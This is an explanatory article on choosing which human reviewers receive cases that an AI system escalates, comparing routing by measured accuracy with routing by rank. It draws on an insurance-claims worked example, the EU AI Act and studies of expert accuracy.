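# Choosing who reviews the cases an AI escalates, by measured accuracy or by rank

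## What an escalation is and why the receiver matters

An AI system escalates a case when it hands the case to a person instead of deciding it. Organisations use escalation in insurance claims, customer service, medical audits and software changes. Typically the system settles the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. The reviewer is the person who receives an escalated case and judges it. The accountable owner, who may or may not be the reviewer, has the formal power to act on that judgement and answers for the result. The routing rule determines which reviewer receives each escalated case.

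The term is older than AI agents. In IT service management, escalation means a change of responsibility for a case, and EGI's *Escalation*, a glossary entry based on the FitSM-0 service standard, lists two basic types. Hierarchical escalation moves the case to someone with more authority, and functional escalation moves it to someone with different competencies or privileges. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* lists the same two types and adds that IT managers must hear about a serious incident "for informational purposes at least", so a manager can be on the escalation path without judging anything.

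*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, treats the escalation route as part of deployment. It recommends that every escalated item include the name of the decision owner, the outcome at stake, the evidence, the available options and the reason the automation could not decide. If nobody can name an owner, nobody is accountable for the verdict.

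### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 10,000 claims a month. It settles 9,000 itself and gets 97% of those right, which leaves 270 errors. It escalates the other 1,000, which are harder. If the system had to settle those too, it would get only 70% of them right, adding 300 errors for a total of 570.

How reliable the whole arrangement is depends on who judges the 1,000. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for this. They work mostly at the company Scale AI, and READY is their method for testing whether an AI agent, with people checking part of its output, meets a required level of reliability. In plain notation:

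reliability = (share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share escalated × reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases)

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the insurer gets 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.963, or 370 errors in 10,000 claims. Other reviewers give other totals:

| Who judges the 1,000 escalated claims | Errors among the 1,000 | Errors among all 10,000 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
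| Reviewer with 90% accuracy | 100 | 370 | 96.3% |
| Reviewer with 70% accuracy | 300 | 570 | 94.3% |
| Reviewer with 65% accuracy | 350 | 620 | 93.8% |
| The AI itself, made to answer | 300 | 570 | 94.3% |

A month of work by the reviewer with 70% accuracy removes no errors on balance, and the reviewer with 65% accuracy leaves more errors than there would be with no escalation. Each additional percentage point of reviewer accuracy means ten more claims decided correctly each month. Even a perfect reviewer would raise overall accuracy only to 97.3%, because the 270 errors among the accepted claims never reach a person.

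An insurer rarely has just one reviewer, so the last term of the formula is an average over whoever gets the cases. If one reviewer with 90% accuracy and one with 65% split the 1,000 claims equally, they make 225 errors between them and the monthly total is 495. If the more accurate one takes 700 and the other 300, changing only the routing rule and keeping the same staff and AI, the total falls to 445.

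### How much rests on the reviewer's figure

Chatrath and colleagues applied their formula to audits of hospital records. An AI agent read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as escalated to a clinician. They tested sixteen AI systems on 750 cases each.

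The benchmark did not include a human review of every escalated case, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the clinicians reviewing them would be right 90% of the time, and then tried other values. At 90%, no combination of AI and reviewer could exceed 90% reliability, because even the AI answers that were not escalated were correct less than 90% of the time. When they lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of cases going to review rose from 53% to 76%. At that rate, every case went to a person in 311 of 496 combinations of AI system and reliability target.

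They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement would still meet a target of 76% reliability. It was about 66% with the AI model GPT-5.5 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna, so a hospital using GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if its clinicians were 88% accurate instead of the assumed 90%. By the same calculation, the insurer needs reviewers who are right on at least 87% of escalated claims to get 96% of all claims right.

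A reviewer's everyday work is the wrong source for that figure because escalation selects which cases people see. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a different threshold may send people a systematically harder set. The AI's accuracy in the example drops from 97% to 70% between the two groups of claims, and a person's may well drop too.

The reason for an escalation can matter as much as the difficulty of the case. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an AI agent handled chats and human workers stepped in on some of them. On average, the workers could make up for the AI's technical limits, though it took extra time. They were much less effective at restoring service quality once the customer's mood had worsened.

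### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases that a person or a system gets right. A reviewer who judges 200 claims and gets 180 right has an accuracy of 90%. Escalated accuracy is the same share on escalated cases only. It can be measured for the AI as well as for reviewers, and the AI's is 70% in the example. Both measures depend on how "right" is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict as a success only if the AI had also avoided serious faults in its investigation, success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system. An insurer similarly has to decide whether a correct refusal counts as right if it cites the wrong clause of the policy.

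Accuracy also counts paying an invalid claim and refusing a valid one as the same mistake. Sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of the target cases, here invalid claims, that the reviewer catches. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases, here valid claims, that the reviewer lets through.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 escalated claims are invalid and 600 are valid. Anna refuses 320 of the invalid claims and pays 580 of the valid ones, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 97%. Ben refuses 380 of the invalid claims and pays 520 of the valid ones, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of about 87%. Both are right on 900 claims, an accuracy of 90%. But Anna wrongly pays 80 claims and wrongly refuses 20, while Ben wrongly pays 20 and wrongly refuses 80. Which reviewer the insurer should prefer depends on how much each kind of error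 costs and who bears that cost.

Their equal accuracy also depends on the mix of valid and invalid claims. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were invalid and both worked as before, Anna would get 950 right and Ben 875. A reviewer's accuracy on one stream of cases therefore does not carry over to another with a different share of invalid claims.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. A reviewer who marks 100 judgements as "90% sure" is well calibrated if 90 of them are right and overconfident if only 70 are. The AI systems in the hospital audits were overconfident, but how much depended on the answer they gave. When they answered "yes", their average confidence was 89% and they were right 86% of the time. When they answered that the case was medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80%, but they were right only 34% of the time.

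Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for deciding what to escalate. If the claims that the AI marks at 95% are right more often than those it marks at 80%, the insurer can set a threshold between those two levels even though both numbers are too high. Chatrath and colleagues need only this ordering for their thresholds. Calibration is necessary when someone reads the number as a probability, for example to weigh a reviewer's "80% sure" against the AI's 70%.

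### Rank, experience, reputation and demonstrated competence

People may call a reviewer "senior" because of rank, length of service or reputation, and they often assume that a senior reviewer is also accurate. A routing rule has to treat rank, service, reputation and accuracy separately, because an organisation finds out about each in a different way.

Rank is a person's position in the organisation's hierarchy, as shown on the organisation chart. The head of claims outranks a team leader, who outranks an adjuster. Experience is the time someone has spent on the work or the number of cases they have handled, as recorded in personnel files or case logs. An adjuster with 25 years of motor claims has a great deal of experience but may have no rank. Reputation is what colleagues believe about someone's judgement, and learning it requires asking them. For example, everyone in an office may take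 their questions about water damage to the same person. Formal qualifications, such as an adjuster's licence, show that someone met a standard at one point in time.

Demonstrated competence is accuracy measured on cases like those the AI escalates, under the conditions in which the reviewer will work. A high score on routine claims does not count, because the escalated ones are harder. A score earned with no time limit does not count either if the real queue allows six minutes a claim and shows the AI's answer, which can lead to automation bias (following a machine's wrong answer because the machine gave it). To establish competence, the insurer needs cases with known answers and a count of how many the reviewer got right.

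One person may of course have all four.

### How organisations choose the receiver

Many organisations send an escalated case to someone with more authority. In claims handling, that authority is often defined by a monetary limit. At Sedgwick County, the Risk Management Coordinator may settle workers' compensation claims of less than $30,000. Under the self-insurance policy of the City of Lincoln (2026), the Risk Management Division authorises claim payments "within delegated authority limits". An insurer that copies these payment rules into its routing rule also uses them to choose who judges the case. Regulators' guidance points towards hierarchy too. The law firm McDermott's summary of the US insurance regulators' bulletin on AI includes "clearly defined chains of command" in the governance structure an insurer should have.

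Other routing rules go by job title or skill label. State Senator Bradley's Florida bill, *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2025), would require a "qualified human professional" to review every denial. Its examples include a supervisor, a claims manager or a licensed adjuster with authority over the claim. Insurers would have to record the reviewer's name and title, the time of the review and the basis for the denial, but not whether the reviewer was right. A later Florida bill defined the reviewer by legal authority to adjust or deny a claim and, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 527* analysis, required that person to analyse the claim independently of any AI system. That bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) page.

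Contact centres use finer labels. In Amazon's contact-centre software, an administrator rates each member of staff from 1 to 5 on attributes such as a language or a product. AWS's *Optimize routing using queues and proficiencies in Amazon Connect* suggests setting these levels automatically from progress through training courses, and does not mention accuracy on past cases. In one of its examples, the system looks for someone at level 5 on every attribute, accepts level 3 after five seconds, and after another five seconds accepts anyone with some experience of the manufacturer. Length of service sometimes stands in for skill. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches support for routing to a specific range of agent* (2024) proposes sending simple contacts to new hires and difficult ones to "tenured agents".

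The remaining method is to pick whoever is free. The messaging company respond.io lets an AI agent hand a conversation it cannot resolve to a human team. Tan explains in *AI Agent Action* that the conversation then goes either to the next team member in rotation, which is the default, or to the member with the fewest open conversations.

Many systems combine a label with availability. Microsoft's *Assignment methods in unified routing* describes software that filters staff by skill, presence and capacity, then orders those who remain by spare capacity, by rotation or by how long ago they finished their last conversation. In Microsoft's example, three people have the "coffee refund" skill and equal capacity, and the next refund request goes to Lesa because her last assignment was the earliest of the three.

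Measured routing would change the information used to make that choice. Suppose the insurer's AI escalates a disputed claim for water damage. At present the claim might go to the team's supervisor, to an adjuster labeled "property, level 4", or to the next person in the rotation. Under measured routing, the insurer would record how often each reviewer had been right on claims of this kind and use that record to choose among the people available. Much of the software could stay the same. Microsoft's customers can already write their own rules for selecting and ordering staff, and AWS lets customers supply routing criteria from an external data store while a contact is waiting. Limits on who may approve payments would also stay, so a claim above a reviewer's limit would still need the accountable owner's signature.

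However, the insurer would have to do work that none of the usual methods requires. It would need to find out the right answer for at least some escalated claims, record who made each judgement, and repeat this as staff, claims and the AI change. It would also hold a new and sensitive kind of personnel record. Microsoft already warns customers not to base decisions about pay or seniority on one of its assignment methods, which tracks only how busy people are.

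## Separating the judgement from the authority to act

Measured accuracy helps an insurer find the person most likely to judge a claim correctly, but it does not determine who may pay the claim or whether the insurer should make an exception to its own rules. The first step in building a routing rule is therefore to sort escalations by what they need. Some need a judgement with a checkable answer, some need a choice between values or policies, and some need permission to spend money, disclose information or accept a risk.

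### Sorting one claim

Suppose a policyholder claims $48,000 for a kitchen ruined by water. The policy covers a burst pipe and excludes a slow leak, and the photographs fit either. The policyholder was also in hospital after the damage and reported it 20 days late. The AI escalates the claim as a single case, but the case contains four requests:

| Request | What it asks for | Who should receive it |
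|---|---|---|
| Did the pipe burst or leak slowly? | A checkable judgement | The available reviewer with the best record on water damage |
| Should a hospital stay excuse a late report? | A choice of policy | The head of claims |
| May the insurer spend $3,000 on an engineer's inspection? | Permission | Whoever holds the inspection budget |
| May the insurer pay $48,000? | Permission | Someone with a payment limit of at least $48,000 |

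The head of claims should answer first, because a refusal to excuse the late report makes the inspection pointless.

One way to sort a request is to ask what could prove an answer wrong. If a reviewer says "burst" and an engineer then opens the wall and finds rot that took months to form, the reviewer was wrong. The insurer can count such errors, so it can measure a reviewer's accuracy on these questions.

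Whether to excuse the late report is a policy choice that doesn't depend on what is behind the wall. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree, because one gives more weight to hardship and the other to treating all policyholders alike. The insurer could score reviewers on such requests only against the head of claims' past decisions, so a high score would show that a reviewer thinks like the head of claims. However, a policy choice can make later cases checkable. Once the head of claims decides that a hospital stay extends the deadline by the length of the stay, a reviewer only needs to read the dates correctly to decide the next such claim.

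Whether an approval is valid depends on who gives it. An adjuster with a $25,000 limit who approves a $48,000 claim for a burst pipe has exceeded that limit even if the pipe did burst. But a request for permission often includes a question whose answer can be checked. Suppose the request is for a $3,000 inspection. The insurer would otherwise pay the claim, and the reviewer estimates a 15% chance that the inspection will reveal a slow leak, which the policy doesn't cover. The expected saving is 0.15 × $48,000 = $7,200, which is more than the inspection costs. Over many claims, the insurer can check whether inspections reveal slow leaks in about 15% of the cases where the reviewer estimated 15%. The budget holder still decides whether to spend the money, and may have enough for only ten inspections that month.

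Some answers can be checked only with expert work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the answer, and with long-range planning, where no ground truth exists. If the dispute were about the wording of the water exclusion, the insurer could ask three coverage lawyers and treat their majority view as correct. Reviewers' scores would then measure agreement with that majority view.

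### The case for rank

For policy choices and permissions, sending the case up the hierarchy is often right, because rank comes with things that accuracy does not.

Rank most obviously confers the power to act. A head of claims can delegate some of that power, but no more than the position carries. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to software. In its design, escalation is one of six ways to interrupt an agent, and each link in a chain of delegation has strictly less authority than the one before.

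Rank also determines who answers for the result. When a policyholder sues or a regulator asks questions, someone has to explain the decision and bear the consequences. A person who expects to do that has a reason to read the file. Outsiders, too, can find the head of claims without knowing how the insurer divides its work.

Senior people may know confidential facts. Perhaps the insurer is investigating the plumber whose report supports the water claim, and only the head of claims and two investigators know. Such a fact can change the answer to a checkable question, and a reviewer's accuracy on complete files is weak evidence of their accuracy on files missing a crucial fact. The insurer should share the fact with the reviewer if it can. Otherwise it should choose the most accurate person among those allowed to know.

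Finally, a senior manager is better placed to see a decision's wider effects. The reviewer sees one late report, while the head of claims may know that 200 policyholders a year report late, with claims averaging $5,000, so excusing them all would cost $1 million a year.

Rank also has a practical advantage, because the organisation chart exists on the first day, whereas a useful record of accuracy may take months to build. For rare questions, rank may be the only workable default. These advantages don't make the head of claims better at telling a burst pipe from a slow leak. Whether senior people are more accurate is a separate, empirical question.

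### Deference to expertise

The best-known argument against relying on rank comes from research on high reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. The research began with aircraft carrier flight decks, an electricity system and an air traffic control centre. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) name "deference to expertise" as one of five principles that such organisations follow. They argue that in a rigid hierarchy, errors at the top combine with errors lower down to create a bigger problem that is harder to understand. High reliability organisations therefore let front-line staff make decisions, and "authority migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of their rank".

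In this account the expert makes the decision rather than only giving an opinion, but the hierarchy remains. Weick and Sutcliffe describe three modes of operating (normal, up-tempo and crisis). According to a summary of their 2001 edition on the website of Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the hierarchy loosens "especially during high tempo periods".

Research on hospital trauma teams shows more clearly what the commander keeps. The main study is *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006). *Doing No Harm* (Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, 2010) summarises it as finding that the best leaders handed leadership of the team to junior members, depending on how severe the case was and how much expertise the junior had. The senior doctor thus kept the decision about who should lead. According to an article from ADLM, a laboratory medicine association, the more urgent an emergency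 is, the more leaders should clear obstacles and the less they should direct the immediate work. If a laboratory's main instrument fails, a high-ranking pathologist who does not know the instrument is little help in fixing it.

Weick and Sutcliffe use the American bank Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, to show what happens without deference. In 2003 its compliance department sampled 270 loans from a subprime lender the bank owned and found critical errors in 40% of them. In 2005 the chief risk officer, James Vanasek, warned the executive committee in writing against taking on more risk. The bank carried on, and Vanasek resigned. His successor, Ron Cathcart, told the chief executive that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank, and the chief executive walked out before Cathcart finished. Both risk officers held senior posts, but their rank was not enough, because management could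 ignore their judgement without giving a reason.

This research is limited evidence for a routing rule. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledge that the three original organisations were all "best of their class", so studying them cannot show whether mediocre organisations defer to experts just as often. Washington Mutual provides a contrast, but Weick and Sutcliffe chose it knowing that it had collapsed, and they expect some readers to find the analysis too easy. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) criticises the field for oversimplifying the processes that undermine its recommendations.

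A claims office also differs from a flight deck, where the crew may have seconds to act and can see things that a distant commander cannot. A claim can usually wait a day for a signature, so the insurer can have an expert judge it without changing who has the authority to act.

The principle also includes no method for finding the expert. Weick and Sutcliffe's chapter on it, *Principle 5*, opens with a quotation from Agnew, Ford and Hayes, who observe that snake oil salesmen and radiologists both meet the minimum criterion for expertise, which is that some group perceives them as experts. An insurer that defers to expertise without measuring it may choose reviewers by reputation instead of rank.

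### A reviewer judges and an owner signs

The insurer can get the benefit of both accuracy and rank by giving them to different roles. The reviewer answers the checkable question, and the accountable owner decides what the insurer will do. For the water claim, this works as follows:

1. The routing rule sends the question "burst or slow leak?" to a reviewer with a good record on water damage.
2. The reviewer records a verdict, a confidence level and the main evidence, without knowing which answer the owner would prefer.
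3. The owner reads the verdict together with any confidential facts, applies the policy on late reports and checks the payment limit.
4. The owner approves or refuses payment and signs.

The owner does not have to judge the pipe again. By signing, the owner confirms that the verdict is fit to rely on and accepts responsibility for the payment or refusal.

One person can often fill both roles. If 800 of the 1,000 escalated claims fall within the reviewers' payment limits and raise no policy question, the reviewers can sign those themselves. Owners then spend about 17 hours a month on the other 200, at five minutes each.

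The two-role design makes the request to an expert automatic. If an insurer instead left the case with the owner, it would have to trust the owner to consult one. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *If in doubt ask the expert* warns that people often do not seek out the colleague with the most expertise, and recommends processes that make asking easy and safe.

### When the owner disagrees

An owner may depart from a verdict as a matter of policy or because they dispute the facts. Suppose the reviewer finds a slow leak. The owner may accept that finding and pay anyway, because an employee had wrongly told the policyholder that leaks were covered. This is a policy choice, and the reviewer's verdict should stay in the record unchanged. If the owner instead believes that the pipe burst, the dispute is about a fact.

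In a factual dispute, the insurer can ask a second reviewer with a good record to judge the claim without seeing either opinion. The owner still makes the final decision but has to write down a reason for overruling the reviewers. If the decision cannot wait, the owner decides at once and the second review happens afterward.

The log should contain the reviewer's original verdict and confidence, the owner's decision, the time of each, the type of disagreement and the evidence the owner relied on. When someone later learns the truth, it should go into the same entry. Owners usually outrank reviewers and may control the system that holds the log, so neither should be able to rewrite an entry unnoticed. Tallam proposes tamper-evident records for every decision about an AI agent's actions, and the tamper detection worked as designed in a test implementation.

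With such a log, the insurer can also measure the owner's accuracy. Suppose owners overrode reviewers on factual grounds 40 times in a year, and later evidence showed that the reviewer was right in 26 cases and the owner in 14. The overrides then added a net 12 errors. If each had been equally likely to be right, reviewers would have done at least this well by chance about 4% of the time. The insurer might then require a second review before any factual override. If owners had instead been right in 26 cases, the insurer should find out what they knew and give reviewers the same information. This count should exclude overrides on policy grounds. If owners can avoid being scored by labelling a factual dispute as policy, someone else should check a sample of the labels.

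### Does the split blur responsibility?

A critic could object that when two people share a decision, each can blame the other. The reviewer can claim to have only advised, and the owner can claim to have only relied on the expert. A manager who both judges and signs has neither excuse. The case of Washington Mutual partly supports this objection. According to Weick and Sutcliffe, each risk officer there reported to both the chief risk officer and the head of a business unit, and the person overseeing risk had less power than the person running the business.

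The reviewer answers for the verdict, given the evidence in the file, and the owner answers for the action, including the choice to rely on that verdict or reject it. Because Vanasek's warning was in writing, people can tell years later who judged the risk and who chose to take it. If a manager instead asks a colleague in the corridor and then signs alone, the record shows only the manager's name, and nobody can trace the judgement.

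According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to define and allocate four separate responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm to the public or the EU market from the most capable models. The code is a precedent for splitting roles clearly, but it does not show that a split leads to better decisions on individual cases.

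Separating the judgement from the authority to act fails if the owner signs without reading the files. A year with no overrides could mean that the reviewers are excellent or that the owner approves everything. The insurer can compare the owner's signing times with the length of the files, and it should not ask one owner to sign more cases than they can read.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Paragraph 2 of the EU AI Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither seniority alone nor a good record without authority would meet that test. The paragraph does not define competence as measured accuracy. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources,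 which leaves room for separate reviewer and owner roles. But a deployer that counts the reviewer as an overseer should give the reviewer some authority, for instance to set aside the AI's answer, even if the owner controls the payment.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, and its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An AI system that settles water damage claims is therefore outside that entry.

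The routing rule, however, may count as high-risk. Annex III, point 4(b), includes AI systems meant "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", as well as systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give both parts a broad scope. Performance ratings count as personal traits or characteristics, and performance includes the quality of someone's work. The examples include a law firm's system that scores associates on factors such as billing hours and turnaround times, then uses the scores to allocate client matters, and a retailer's system that gives the highest-performing workers the most important shifts. Software that scores reviewers and sends the hardest claims to the most accurate ones looks much like these systems.

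By contrast, the Commission says point 4(b) does not cover allocating tasks by availability or by a required professional accreditation. Choosing a reviewer by who is free or who holds a licence, as is common, would therefore avoid duties that might apply to routing by measured accuracy. An insurer could argue that accuracy on test cases is an objective job requirement, like a licence, but the guidelines' treatment of performance ratings suggests otherwise. Under the guidelines, a system that only recommends who should assess an application for public benefits is outside the entry on public benefits, but it could still fall under the employment entry.

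In the Commission's reading, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so having a manager approve each assignment would not change it. A supervisor who assigns claims by hand, using scores that people compiled without AI, is not using an AI system for the task. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft for consultation, and a court could read the Act differently.

If the routing system were classified as high-risk, the insurer could still route cases by measured accuracy, but it would have to meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 26(2), it would need a competent person with the authority to oversee the routing system itself.

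These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. For a system already in use by then, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

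## Whether rank and experience predict accuracy

When an escalated case requires the reviewer to answer a checkable question, such as whether a pipe burst or leaked slowly, rank is a good basis for choosing the reviewer only if higher-ranking people answer such questions more accurately. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. They have more often compared accuracy with standing among colleagues, years of experience or professional grade.

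### Standing among colleagues

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked whether the people experts regard most highly are also the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. The experts ranged from newcomers to people with 40 years in their field.

After brief introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each to do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions with known answers, giving a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. They saw one another's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and answered again in private.

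To score people's best guesses, Burgman and colleagues rescaled the guesses and the true answer for each question so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. The error on a question was the absolute value of log₁₀[(guess + 1) / (truth + 1)], and a person's score was their average error, so lower was better.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people had only heard each other speak for about a minute. Status also rose with years of experience, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84. Its correlation with error was much weaker:

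| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

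A negative correlation means that people with higher status were closer to the truth. Five of the six correlations after discussion are negative, although one of them is practically zero. None of the twelve is statistically significant, but in groups this small a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to 0.55, depending on group size, to be significant. The −0.44 in the risk analysis workshop fell just short of significance.

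The average of the six correlations, weighted toward the larger groups, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from −0.36 to just above zero. With a correlation of that size, choosing the higher-status person from a random pair would identify the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The real link may be stronger than it appears, because five to ten questions are a noisy measure of anyone's accuracy, and noise weakens correlations. If two such tests of the same people correlated at only 0.4, a true correlation of −0.50 would appear as about −0.32, and the observed −0.18 would correspond to a true value of nearly −0.3. The scoring adds more noise, because one wild guess stretches the scale for a question so far that everyone else seems almost equally accurate on it.

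Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status cannot identify the accurate people in a group, and that only testing can. But their data are also compatible with a weak link between status and accuracy, which would make status a poor guide but not a worthless one. In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's, or more accurate, though only the group's answer had the benefit of the discussion.

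A later study, which Burgman co-authored, used the same scoring method and had a similar result. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to make predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef, and later checked 13 of the predictions. Professors and doctors were not clearly more accurate than people without those titles, and neither age nor affiliation made a clear difference. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy within a subject either, although some subjects had only one question. The most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended for the study.

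### The first years and the later ones

Experience does matter in some work. An abstract in Mohd Azmil, Bansal and colleagues (2016), *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, compares 59 new readers of mammograms in the UK with 726 experienced ones on test cases. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers and the experienced ones 86%. The abstract's figures show specificity of 86% for the new readers and 84% for the experienced ones, but its text describes the new readers' specificity as lower.

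If the figures are right, experienced readers would judge about 85% of cases correctly when half the cases are cancers, and new readers about 79%. If only 10% were cancers, the new readers would be right slightly more often because they raise fewer false alarms. They would still miss twice as many cancers (28% instead of 14%), so a screening service would have good reason to prefer the experienced readers.

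Senior intelligence analysts also did better than junior ones. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made over about six years. They measured discrimination, the chance that an analyst gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909.

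"Senior" here mostly meant more than four years in the unit, not a higher grade. The comparison also did not adjust for difficulty, which mattered at least as much as seniority. Discrimination was 0.966 on easier forecasts and 0.913 on harder ones. Managers reviewed the forecasts and analysts consulted colleagues, so the scores partly reflect the organisation's work. The many forecasts came from only 15 people, two of whom moved from junior to senior during the study.

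Evidence from medicine seems to contradict these findings. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic review*, gathered 62 evaluations of how physicians' performance varied with age or years in practice. Longer-serving physicians did worse on every outcome in 32 of them and on some outcomes in 13 more. Another 13 found no association. Only one found that performance rose with experience on every outcome, and one more found this on some outcomes.

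But according to NEJM Clinician, these evaluations covered knowledge, health outcomes and adherence to recommended standards for diagnosis, screening, prevention and therapy. They mostly did not test how well physicians judge hard cases. Standards change, so a physician who trained 30 years ago has more to unlearn than a recent graduate. Experienced claims adjusters would have the same disadvantage if their office tested them on policy wording it rewrote last year.

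The studies also cover different stages of a career. The mammogram readers were either new or experienced, and the analysts were divided into junior and senior at about four years. Choudhry and colleagues mostly compared physicians who had already finished medical school, some of them decades earlier. These results would all fit a pattern in which accuracy rises quickly at first, levels off, and later falls if people don't keep up with changes in their field. None of the studies followed the same people through a whole career, so this is only a plausible reading.

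In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) showed 30 photographs of chronic wounds to 481 clinicians in Germany and asked whether the skin was macerated, meaning swollen and soft from prolonged contact with fluid. Clinicians with up to five years of experience were right 73% of the time, and those with more experience were right 80% of the time. After adjusting for qualifications, confidence and other characteristics, they found that additional years of experience made no detectable difference.

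A relevant qualification mattered more. Dermatologists, dermatology residents and certified wound nurses were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for other clinicians, and the gap was still about eight percentage points after adjustment. However, the correct answers were those that wound experts agreed on unanimously, and most of these experts held the same certification, so the test may favour people with similar training. It also used only clear cases, unlike most of what an AI escalates. All the measured characteristics together explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, so clinicians with similar characteristics still differed widely.

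### Formal rank

Hospitals have a formal ladder, and surgeons offer some of the closest evidence on rank. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed studies in which surgeons predicted, without a scoring tool, which patients would die or have complications. Four studies reported discrimination separately for consultants, the senior grade in British hospitals, and trainees:

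| Patients and predicted outcome | Consultants | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Leg amputations: death within 30 days | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Leg amputations: complications within 30 days | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Leg amputations: further surgery within 30 days | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Leg amputations: death within a year | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Leg amputations: further surgery within a year | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 216 US patients: complications | 0.72 | 0.56 |
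| 286 US patients: complications | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 859 UK patients: complications | 0.76 | 0.82 (senior), 0.85 (junior) |

Consultants did better than trainees in three studies. In the fourth, junior registrars did best, followed by senior registrars and then consultants. Yang and colleagues point out that 24 surgeons made 92% of the predictions in that study, so a few individuals could have produced the result. The studies that favour consultants are not decisive either, because in both US studies the margins of error for consultants and trainees overlap.

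The gaps in the amputation study were largest for death and further surgery within 30 days. Yang and colleagues suggest that judging whether a patient will need another operation takes specialist knowledge that consultants have had more chance to acquire. If so, seniority should help an insurer most on questions that its senior staff have often dealt with themselves.

Even these comparisons do not isolate rank, because a consultant normally has more training and more years of practice than a trainee. None of the studies here compares a manager with a specialist who does the work every day, which is the choice an insurer faces between the head of claims and an adjuster with 15 years of water damage claims. *How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey at an engineering education conference in which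 academic rank did not correlate with how well authors predicted the reviews of their papers, but only 60 authors responded over two years.

### Do senior people know when they might be wrong?

There is only weak evidence that a senior reviewer's "90% sure" is more trustworthy than a junior's. If it is, the senior could be more useful without being more accurate.

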